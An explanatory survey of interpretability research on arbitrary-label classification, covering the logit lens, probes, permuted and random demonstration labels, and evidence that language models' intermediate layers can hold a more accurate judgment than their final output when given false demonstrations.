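# Arbitrary-label classification tasks as a test of hidden answers in language models

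## What the test asks and the terms it needs

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the reader never sees the long computation that produces each token. Arbitrary-label classification is one way to examine that computation. A researcher gives the model a sorting task with a known answer, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and has it reply with labels that mean nothing for the task, such as "A" and "B". The researcher then checks the network stage by stage to find where the answer first appears. The aim is to learn whether a model can hold an answer internally before stating it, or without ever stating it.

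The prompt of a film-review experiment in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) includes the review "Well-rounded tribute" with the label "A". If the correct label were "Positive", a model would need to do little more than work out that the review is favourable and produce an English word for favourable. With the label "A", it must also work out from the prompt which letter stands for which verdict, because the letter has no inherent connection with praise.

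The *judgment* is the model's internal assessment of whether the review is favourable, regardless of which label expresses it. The *label mapping* is the rule that assigns a label to each judgment. The *emitted label* is the label the model outputs. When a model emits "B" for a favourable review that should get "A", it may have misjudged the review, or it may have judged correctly and applied the mapping backwards. With only two labels, either error produces the same output, and making both errors produces the correct label.

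Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, proposed that a model first runs an "inference function", which builds a representation of the answer, and then a "verbalization function", which converts that representation into whatever label words the prompt uses. On their hypothesis, the inference function stays the same when the label words change. But a model could instead copy the label of the most similar review in the prompt without ever forming a judgment independent of the labels, so the order of the steps needs to be tested.

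### Layers, hidden states and the logit lens

The models in question are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. For each token position the model carries a vector of numbers, the *hidden state*, and each layer adds an update to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step from one layer to the next as

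$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer contributes. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, also known as the unembedding matrix and written $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 rows in GPT-2). The result is one score per token, its *logit*, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. For a classification prompt the hidden state that matters most is the one at the final token, typically the colon after "Answer", since the label comes next.

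In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried applying the output step early. The post, *interpreting GPT*, introduced the method under the name *logit lens*:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before the output matrix. The formula treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing, and it ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer. We can therefore check whether "A" outranks "B" at any layer without training anything. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that a middle layer may store information in a format that the output matrix is not suited to decode. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer to address this.

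A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen property from the hidden states. It can use whatever direction the property lies in, whereas the logit lens uses only the directions that the model's own output step uses. Halawi and colleagues argue that this makes success with the logit lens more informative than success with a probe. If the logit lens succeeds, a probe would too, but a probe can succeed where the logit lens fails. This often happens on easy tasks with large hidden states, so probe studies need controls.

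Most of these experiments use *few-shot prompts*, which set the task through worked examples, or *demonstrations*, each consisting of an input and its label. In one prompt, "Well-rounded tribute" has the label "A", "Saw how bad this movie was" has the label "B", and a new review, "Skip this dreck.", follows without a label. The correct continuation is "B". With two equally frequent classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy, the *chance* level.

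A model can score at chance even when it distinguishes the classes, because models often favour one label whatever the input. For example, a model might give "A" a probability of 70% for favourable reviews and 60% for unfavourable ones. It would answer "A" every time and score 50%, although its probabilities separate the two kinds of review perfectly. Halawi and colleagues therefore report *calibrated* accuracy, which in a two-class task counts an answer as correct when the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. The model in the example would score 100% on this measure.

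### Why meaningful labels confound the test

Suppose a researcher applies the logit lens halfway up the network to a prompt with the labels "Positive" and "Negative", and finds that "Positive" scores higher than "Negative". A hidden state that represents favourable text may favour the word "Positive" simply because the two often occur together in ordinary writing, and the demonstrations may have had no effect. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model has already done the task.

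Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found direct evidence of such a link in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They looked for a single direction in the hidden states of several small models that tracks whether text is favourable. They then gave one of the models, Pythia-1.4b, film-review phrases with no demonstrations, paired each favourable phrase with an unfavourable one of equal length, and exchanged only the component along the sentiment direction, in one layer. The model's preference between "Positive" and "Negative" reversed in 53.5% of cases, against 0.6% for a random direction. This was the best result of several methods, and it used a direction that the researchers had optimised, on other sentences, for its effect on the output. A direction they computed by subtracting average states reversed 17.4%. So the sentiment direction only partly drives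 the label, but it does so without any mapping in the prompt.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measures how much word meaning contributes when the prompt also contains demonstrations. It uses the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label. Each prompt was run once with natural labels (such as "animal" and "food" for sentences on those topics) and once with the two words exchanged throughout. Word meaning and the demonstrations favor the same label in the first run and opposite labels in the second, so half the sum of the two margins gives the contribution of the demonstrations, and half the difference gives that of word meaning. In Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, the margins were 5.40 with natural labels and 0.35 with exchanged labels, which gives about 2.87 for the demonstrations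 and 2.52 for word meaning. Nearly half of the margin with natural labels therefore came from word meaning rather than the mapping in the prompt. The split was also roughly even in two other models of similar size.

The letter "A" does not itself express praise. Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, call such labels "semantically unrelated" and use "foo" and "bar". Because these labels don't describe the classes, a model can work out the right answer only from the pairs of inputs and labels in the prompt. Some seemingly arbitrary labels still have associations, however. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that even "0" leans towards negative, and they drew a new random mapping for every prompt to average out this bias. The same precaution seems wise for "A", which is also a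 good mark at school.

Replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary ones also makes the mapping harder to use. In Gao and Gao's data, Qwen3-4B's margin was 1.62 with "foo" and "bar", well below its margin of 2.87 for following the demonstrations when the labels were words. If an arbitrary label appears late or weakly in the layers, this difficulty may be part of the reason.

### An invented example with two numbers

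A toy model illustrates the logic. It uses invented numbers, omits LayerNorm, and has a hidden state with just two entries. The first entry carries sentiment and sets the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative". The second sets the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". If a difference in logits is $d$, the first label of the pair gets a fraction $1/(1+e^{-d})$ of the two labels' combined probability.

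| Hidden state for a favourable review | "Positive" rather than "Negative" | "A" rather than "B" |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), middle layer | 88% | 50% |
| (2, 2), later layer, prompt maps favourable to "A" | 88% | 88% |
| (2, −2), later layer, prompt maps favourable to "B" | 88% | 12% |

At the middle layer, the logit lens gives "Positive" a clear lead over "Negative" but shows no preference between the letters. The sentiment is already fully encoded, because an unfavourable review would give (−2, 0) and a probe could separate the two kinds of review without error. The model has not yet used the mapping. Later layers apply it by writing to the second entry, with a sign that depends on the prompt, and leave the first entry unchanged. A researcher who looked only at "Positive" and "Negative" would think the middle layer held a finished answer, even in a prompt where the right output is "B".

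Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. They define *separability* as the largest share of hidden states that any flat boundary can sort into the right classes. The accuracy of the model's output step can never exceed separability. It equals separability when the direction at right angles to the best boundary matches the difference between the two labels' rows in the output matrix, which they call *alignment*, and no third token outranks both labels. In the toy model, the best separating direction is the first entry. The difference between the rows for "Positive" and "Negative" lies along that direction, so accuracy with those labels equals separability. The difference between the rows for "A" and "B" is at right angles to it, so accuracy with the letters stays at chance in the middle layer even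 though separability is perfect.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a model "has the answer early" can mean two things. The *presence claim* is that the hidden states contain the answer before the output shows it, or without the output ever showing it. The *readability claim* is that the answer takes the form of an output token only in later layers. Both can be true of the same run, as in the toy model, where the judgment is present from the middle layer and the letter becomes readable afterwards. But they need different evidence, and with arbitrary labels the word "answer" is itself ambiguous, since it can refer to the judgment, "favourable", or the letter, "A".

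*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes models whose outputs disagreed with information present inside them. Several models gave the wrong number when counting repetitions of a token, yet linear probes recovered the correct count almost perfectly from the first layers onward. In three failing models, the wrong number became dominant only at 85–93% of the network's depth.

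In addition problems, the answer can become readable late without any disagreement. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) studied LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and found that a stable internal representation of the sum had largely formed by about layer 25. The logit lens first ranked the correct sum highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 28. The model computed the sum and then converted it into output, and nothing in this pattern suggests that it overrode or withheld an answer.

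Classification from demonstrations seems to follow a similar order. Yang and colleagues found, in Llama2-70B with eight demonstrations, that separability rises through the early layers and then levels off, while alignment starts low and rises afterwards. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reproduced the two phases on film reviews and two other datasets. So a chance-level reading for "A" at layer 10 is poor evidence that the model has not yet classified the review. The original logit-lens post warned that hidden states probably hold information that token scores miss, and *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may depend on it. A high reading also needs careful interpretation, because the top-scoring token at one layer can be overtaken at a later one.

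### Two ways of setting the mapping

A prompt can teach the mapping through demonstrations or state it in an instruction. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses only instructions. It assigns "foo" to favourable film reviews and "bar" to unfavourable ones, then swaps the two labels, and does the same with pairs such as "lake" and "river". *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reuses the design with the wording "If a movie review is positive, you need to output", followed by the label.

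An instruction gives the model the mapping, so the model only has to apply it. Demonstrations leave the model to infer the mapping. They also show that the task is to judge reviews, and Pan and colleagues call identifying the task in this way *task recognition*. With the labels "Positive" and "Negative", task recognition can be enough, because the model can rely on what the words mean. With "A" and "B", the model also has to learn what each label stands for, which Pan and colleagues call *task learning*. A model that fails with demonstrations may therefore have failed to infer the mapping, and using an instruction removes that possibility.

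Demonstrations and instructions also seem to rely on partly different attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*) identified the 20 heads that did most to convey a task, once for demonstrations and once for instructions. The two sets shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and only four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. The tasks included matching countries to capitals, and the study dropped a few classification datasets whose answer format is hard to guess from a short instruction, so the result bears only indirectly on film reviews with letter labels. Still, it is a reason not to assume that "A" becomes readable at the same layer after a dozen demonstrations as after a one-line instruction.

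## How models handle arbitrary labels, judged by their outputs

Searching a network's layers for the letter "A" reveals little if the model can't do the relabelled task. If it scores 50% on film reviews because it never learned which letter stands for which sentiment, no layer will favour the correct letter, however well the model judges the reviews. The internal tests therefore depend on simpler experiments, which change the labels in the demonstrations and score only the label the model outputs.

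These experiments are meant to separate what a model learned in *pretraining*, its initial training on large amounts of text, from what it learns from the prompt. The table shows how three designs do this.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Accuracy from prior knowledge of the label words alone | Accuracy from following the demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random: "Positive" or "Negative" by coin toss | High | Chance, since there is no rule to follow |
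| Permuted: "Positive" and "Negative" exchanged throughout | High | Near zero |
| Arbitrary: "foo" for one class, "bar" for the other | Chance | High |

*Permuted labels*, which many papers call flipped or inverted, follow one consistent rule. In the middle row, answers are scored against the true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations perfectly is marked wrong on every answer.

### Random labels

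*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. The tasks came from 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but the two largest models were tested on only six of these. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification. Even demonstrations with only wrong labels gave better results than no demonstrations, although they lowered the classification performance of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, by nearly 10 points. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing which labels were available, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

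So with meaningful labels, a correct "Positive" is weak evidence that a model has used the mapping in the prompt. But the small losses are less striking for three of the models. When these models scored each label directly, they did no better than guessing on many datasets even with correct demonstrations, so they had little accuracy to lose.

Min and colleagues also tried random English words as labels, which lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points when models scored labels directly. But they paired the words with the inputs at random, so the prompt contained no mapping to learn, and the drop doesn't measure how well the models can learn one.

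### Permuted and unrelated labels

Swapping the labels consistently gives the model a rule that conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei, Tay, Lu and colleagues used this design to test OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex families, Google's PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with *instruction tuning* (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). The seven tasks included film-review sentiment, hate speech and textual entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Prompts normally had 16 demonstrations per class.

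The largest InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct labels and 22.5% with fully permuted ones, so it mostly followed the swapped labels. Small models barely changed their answers. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below chance, which suggests that instruction tuning made Flan-PaLM rely more on what the label words mean.

With "foo" and "bar", by contrast, small models lost more accuracy than large ones, but the size a model needed to do well depended on the task. On film reviews, four InstructGPT models scored 80%, 91%, 94% and 93%, listed in what the researchers took to be ascending order of size. On entailment, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and rose well above it only at 540 billion. Film reviews are therefore a sensible choice for tests of models' internals, which usually involve smaller models.

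For the largest Codex model, digits, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "foo" and "bar" as labels, usually in either order. But when Lu and colleagues replaced every word in the inputs with another word from the same prompt, even the largest models fell to chance on almost all the datasets. Arbitrary labels remove the help that label words give, but the model still needs its prior knowledge of what words mean to tell praise from complaint.

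A high score can also overstate how general that judgment is. The smallest InstructGPT model dropped from 80% to 54% when the demonstrations came from one film-review dataset and the test reviews from another, and the next smallest dropped from 91% to 63%. The two larger models stayed at 90% or above. The two smaller models may have learned features of one dataset instead of a general distinction between favourable and unfavourable reviews.

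Models almost always did better with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for a good film, than with permuted ones, such as "Negative" for a good film. On film reviews, the gap reached 74 points for text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model.

The study attributes both abilities to scale, but its evidence on size is imprecise. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, has about 175 billion parameters, but the researchers classed it as small because it behaved like the small models. Training must account for some of the difference.

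### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan and colleagues combined random and arbitrary labels in one study to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They define task recognition by a condition on the model's probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

Here $x_{\text{test}}$ is the new input, $y$ is its label, and the $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and labels of the demonstrations. The model is given the inputs paired with their labels on the left, but only separate collections of inputs and labels on the right. If the two sides are equal, the pairing makes no difference, and the model is relying on task recognition alone. Random labels force the model to rely on task recognition. Arbitrary labels require task learning when the prompt doesn't describe the task.

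The study covered 16 datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations, and the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with model size and the number of demonstrations, though small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and GPT-3 davinci were as accurate with arbitrary labels as with correct natural labels. LLaMA-65B improved but remained less accurate with arbitrary labels.

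The two curves are not perfectly comparable, because the random-label prompts kept their natural wording and the arbitrary-label prompts dropped it. Still, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the distinction by tracing the two abilities to different attention heads.

The result for davinci conflicts with that of Lu and colleagues, who found that the labels "foo" and "bar" badly reduced the same model's performance on many tasks. Pan and colleagues used digits as labels in their main experiments, and their datasets and prompts also differed from Lu's. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Researchers should therefore measure a model's accuracy with the exact prompt format they plan to use before testing its internals.

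### Smaller models since 2025

The 2023 results are a poor guide to how large a newer model must be to perform as well. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reported that the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 averaged 82.1% on eleven language tasks, using demonstrations alone. The 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 82.2% on the same tasks in 2023, though with a different prompt format.

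Gao and Gao compare models within one recent family, Qwen3, on arbitrary labels. Their prompts had twelve demonstrations and covered four distinctions: topic, language, question or statement, and implied sentiment. The table gives the average margin in favour of the label that fits the demonstrations.

| Labels | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
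| "foo" and "bar" | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Natural words | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Permuted natural words | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

A margin of 0.32 makes the right label about 1.4 times as likely as the other, and a margin of 2.43 about 11 times as likely. Even the smallest model therefore favors the right label when labels are arbitrary, while with permuted words it favors neither. Size alone doesn't guarantee this ability, since a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model never learned the arbitrary-label task in training.

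*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reaches a much more negative conclusion about permuted labels, that open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip the meaning of their labels. The experiment tested eight such models on eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations per task. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero in every case. But the measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the permuted label. These always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the permuted mapping perfectly.

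On film reviews, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.5% accuracy against the original labels with one permuted demonstration and 37.4% with eight. Because there were only two classes, it followed the permuted mapping on the other 62.6% of the reviews for which it gave a valid label. The other seven models scored between 47.4% and 81.6% with eight demonstrations. Accuracy was still falling in most of them when the experiment stopped, and every prompt began with an instruction to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG", which may have favoured the ordinary meanings. The models may therefore be able to flip the labels reliably, even though eight demonstrations didn't make them do so in this experiment.

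More demonstrations may not close the gap completely. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with as many demonstrations as their prompts could hold, and permuted labels still usually gave significantly worse results than the default ones. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that permuted demonstrations improved performance on the permuted task in every model it tested, including some with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. Those tasks depended on understanding the text in the prompt, as sentiment classification does.

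The number of classes also matters, because each extra class adds another class-label pair that the model has to learn from the prompt. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, tested arbitrary labels in a task with many categories. Demonstrations with arbitrary labels gave better results than no demonstrations, but the original labels did better than arbitrary ones at every number of demonstrations.

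A model can also adopt new labels without learning any mapping. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested models on descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks", to which the natural answer is "dog". When eight demonstrations used nonsense words as labels, drawn at random from a set of five, four models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Because no rule connected the words to the descriptions, the models could only have learned which answers were available. Evidence that a model has learned what a label such as "foo" stands for must therefore come from its accuracy across both classes, not from its use of the label.

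None of these experiments tested the leading commercial models of 2026. This gap matters less for the internal tests, because reading hidden states requires access to a model's weights, which outside researchers have only for open models.

### Training on arbitrary labels

Training can help a model that fails with arbitrary labels. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 datasets, after removing the instructions and replacing the natural labels with arbitrary ones. They drew the labels from about 30,000 integers, character strings and words, so the model could not memorise a fixed meaning for any of them. They then tested the model on eleven other datasets, with four demonstrations per class and arbitrary labels it had not seen in tuning.

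The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. The instruction, where present, describes the task, and guessing would score 42.4%.

| Flan-PaLM size | Natural labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
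| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

Before tuning, the smallest model scored 63.9% with natural labels and exactly at chance with arbitrary ones. It could do the tasks to some extent but could not express its answers in the new labels, so searching its layers for the correct arbitrary label would have been pointless. After tuning, it beat the untuned 62-billion-parameter model in both arbitrary-label conditions, though it lost some accuracy with natural labels. The ability to learn a mapping therefore depends heavily on training as well as size.

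Symbol tuning also raised accuracy at following permuted labels by 26.5 to 34 points, although the tuning data contained no permuted labels. Instruction tuning had left the models far below chance, so their average performance after symbol tuning was still not significantly better than chance.

Later work extends the idea to mappings stated in words in the prompt. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) gave a speech model definitions that contradicted the usual meanings of the label names. The untuned model kept 17% of its normal performance, and an instruction-tuned version kept 21%. Symbol tuning on demonstrations raised the figure to 47%, and symbol tuning with definitions raised it to 68%. Training directly on permuted labels preserved all of the normal performance. Bornschein and colleagues found that, on a task with "Yes" and "No"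 exchanged, their fine-tuned models did significantly better when the prompt included a statement that all the answers were flipped.

### What a score leaves open

Accuracy shows whether a model has learned a mapping, but not where in the layers the judgment occurs or whether the model judged the input correctly when its output was wrong. In Krishna Kumar's data, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% on film reviews with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight permuted ones. The first score shows that the model can tell the reviews apart. The second fits two explanations equally well: the model may have judged nearly every review correctly and then applied the permuted mapping about half the time, or the contradictory demonstrations may have disrupted the judgment itself.

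Correct answers are ambiguous too, since a model could reach them through the two steps that Tao and colleagues propose or by copying the labels of similar demonstrations. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how a model learns a new mapping, and that it may simply connect the new labels to concepts it already has. Choosing between these explanations requires measurements inside the network, such as the layer-by-layer accuracy that Halawi and colleagues recorded when the model was given false demonstrations.

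## Reading each layer through the output vocabulary

Halawi and colleagues built their study around the conjecture that a model which classifies well without demonstrations still has the right answer when the demonstrations are false, but imitates the false labels anyway. If so, the right answer should appear at some intermediate layer and become less probable before the last one, which researchers can check with the logit lens.

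The study covered 14 text-classification datasets on sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, textual entailment and topic. It used 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an instruction-tuned version of each, four Pythia models, and Llama2-7B. For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 demonstrations each (20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts only shorter prompts) and compared correct labels with permuted ones. In a dataset of news articles, for example, a permutation might label every "World" article "Sports", every "Sports" article "Business", and so on in a cycle. Each prompt had its own demonstrations and permutation.

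The median rule behind calibrated accuracy extends to tasks with more than two classes. With $k$ classes, an answer counts as correct when the right label's probability is above the $(k-1)/k$ quantile of that label's probabilities over the dataset. With four classes, for example, the probability must be in the top quarter of that label's values. Calibration is especially important for intermediate layers. Without it, accuracy at early layers was much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline, although the main effect still appeared on most datasets.

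False demonstrations could lower accuracy by confusing a model or by teaching it the false rule. To tell these apart, Halawi and colleagues used the tasks with more than two classes and counted how often GPT-J chose the label assigned by the permutation. The rate rose steadily, doubling by 40 demonstrations, so the model was learning the rule.

### Overthinking and critical layers

Reading layer 16 with the logit lens amounts to deleting all later layers and taking the model's answer from layer 16. The table shows average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets for the full and shortened models.

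| Model and last layer kept | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, later layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, later layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, layer 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL, layer 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, layer 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Removing GPT-J's later layers raises its score by about ten points when the demonstrations are false and lowers it by 1.5 points when they are correct. Halawi and colleagues call it *overthinking* when a model given false demonstrations does better by stopping early. The gains in the other two models are much smaller, and each average has a stated uncertainty of nearly three points.

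Guessing would average about 37%, given the number of classes in each dataset. After permuted demonstrations, GPT-J's final answers are therefore about as accurate as guesses, and its answers at layer 16 are about 11 points better. But layer 16 reaches 64.0% when the demonstrations are correct, so false demonstrations have already lowered its accuracy by 16 points. The gap at the output is 28 points, of which about 12 arise after layer 16. False demonstrations therefore reduce accuracy less in the middle of the network than at the end, but the middle doesn't keep the right answer intact.

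Up to the *critical layer*, accuracy follows a similar course whether the demonstrations are true or false. After it, accuracy keeps rising with correct labels but falls with permuted ones. The researchers locate this layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In GPT-NeoX it happened at layers 10 to 13, and in GPT2-XL at layers 20 to 24. Random labels and half-correct labels gave similar curves with smaller gaps, of 15 and 12 points respectively after 40 demonstrations.

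The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Halawi and colleagues compared each full model with a shortened version on 16 tasks with false demonstrations, including two extra toy tasks. The shortened version did better on all 16 for Llama2-7B and on 15 for GPT-J, but on only 11 for four other models. A fair coin would give 11 or more heads in 16 tosses about one time in ten. The stopping layer also varied widely, from layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B to layer 36 in GPT2-XL. If the researchers chose it after seeing the curves, the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of stopping early.

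Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found overthinking again on all eight of their classification tasks. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a version of each with extra training to make its intermediate layers more readable. To exploit the effect, their system answers from the first layer whose confidence passes a threshold. If no layer passes, it answers without using the demonstrations. But early stopping may work less well in newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) cites recent studies in which models spread the processing of meaning more evenly over their layers, which makes the scores drift from one layer to the next.

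### Heads that copy false labels

Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which draw on other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Halawi and colleagues separately switched off the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks in GPT-J's layers after 16. Without the late attention heads, accuracy with permuted labels was 47.6%, almost the same as without the late layers altogether. Without the late feed-forward blocks, it was 38.0%, barely above the full model's accuracy. The drop in accuracy in the late layers therefore comes mostly from attention to the demonstrations.

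The researchers suspected a variety of *induction head*. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. A *false induction head*, in their definition, attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations, prefers those that follow inputs of the same class as the new one, and raises the probability of the labels it attends to. For the first two properties they compute a score for each head $h$:

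$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{\#\text{labels}-1}\sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is head $h$'s attention to the label $y_i$ of demonstration $i$ when the model processes the new input $x$. A head that puts no attention on the labels, or spreads its attention over them regardless of class, scores about zero. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

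They then zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. This cut the accuracy gap between correct and permuted demonstrations by 38.3% on average over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by only about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect and sometimes widened the gap. To check the third property, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output. The five heads raised the logit of the permuted label by 6.5 more than that of the correct label, while the average difference for random sets of five heads was −0.04.

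More than half of the gap remained, so other components must contribute. Halawi and colleagues also note that zeroing a head can push the hidden states outside their normal range, and suggest replacing the head's output with its average value instead.

Gao and Gao's results suggest that false induction heads are normal label-reading heads acting on false labels in the prompt. They found about ninety heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B that compare the class of a new sentence with the classes of the demonstrations and copy the labels of those that match. They describe these as induction heads keyed on a class. Their labels were "foo" and "bar", and copying them gave the right answer. The two studies used different models, so the heads can be compared only by function.

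### The film reviews labelled "A" and "B"

A model that sees permuted labels might simply learn that "Negative" stands for a favourable review in that prompt, rather than being misled. Halawi and colleagues tested this relabelling hypothesis with SST-2-A/B, an arbitrary-label version of the standard film-review dataset SST-2. They replaced "Positive" with "A" and "Negative" with "B", and the prompt doesn't explain the letters.

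| Text in the prompt | Correct demonstrations | Swapped demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Review: Well-rounded tribute. | Answer: A. | Answer: B. |
| Review: Saw how bad this movie was. | Answer: B. | Answer: A. |
| Review: Skip this dreck. | Answer: | Answer: |
| *Letter that counts as accurate for the last review* | B | B |

If the model treats permuted labels only as code words, labeling a good film "Negative" is no different from labeling it "B". The logit lens should then give the same layer-by-layer accuracy with both kinds of label.

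Both versions showed overthinking, meaning that accuracy with swapped demonstrations was lower at the final layer than at an earlier one. Stopping early gave better accuracy than chance only with the labels "Positive" and "Negative", not with "A" and "B". Halawi and colleagues concluded that the "ground-truth of demonstration labels is an important factor" in their results.

The result rules out the strict form of the relabelling hypothesis, in which the usual meaning of the label words plays no part at any layer. The design does not support the further conclusions that a model given letters evaluates the review only late in the network, or that it computes a right answer and then discards it. The two reasons for this are inferences from the set-up, not findings of the paper.

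When labels are arbitrary, whether an answer is "accurate" depends on the mapping used to score it. "Positive" means favourable in English, but "A" means favourable only because the experimenters said so. Once the demonstrations are swapped, they consistently pair "B" with praise, and nothing in the prompt indicates that another rule was intended. A model that answers "A" for "Skip this dreck." has followed the prompt correctly but is marked wrong. Suppose its final accuracy is 30%. Scored against the mapping in the prompt, the same answers are 70% accurate, because the two scores add up to 100% when there are two balanced classes. The fall from chance to 30% is therefore a rise from chance to 70% on the task in the prompt, which is ordinary learning from demonstrations. "Overthinking" is a poor term for this, since the later layers get the task right.

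The other concerns the chance-level reading at early layers. If the letters carry no associations, the correct and swapped conditions are the same task with the letters renamed. An early layer could beat chance in the swapped condition only by favouring "A" for favourable reviews against the evidence of the prompt, and nothing about a meaningless letter would cause that. Accuracy in that condition should be at chance before the model uses the mapping and below chance afterwards. The early reading for the letters would look the same whether the model had judged the review correctly by layer 5 or not until layer 20. In the two-number example from the beginning, the middle layer separated the reviews perfectly but still favoured neither "A" nor "B".

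Several accounts of the model therefore predict the same readings:

| What the model does with swapped demonstrations | Early layers, "Positive" and "Negative" | Early layers, "A" and "B" | Final layer, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every label as a code word throughout | Chance | Chance | Below chance |
| Judges the review first, then applies the mapping | Above chance | Chance | Below chance |
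| Links praise to the word "Positive" early, but forms the judgment it uses only later | Above chance | Chance | Below chance |

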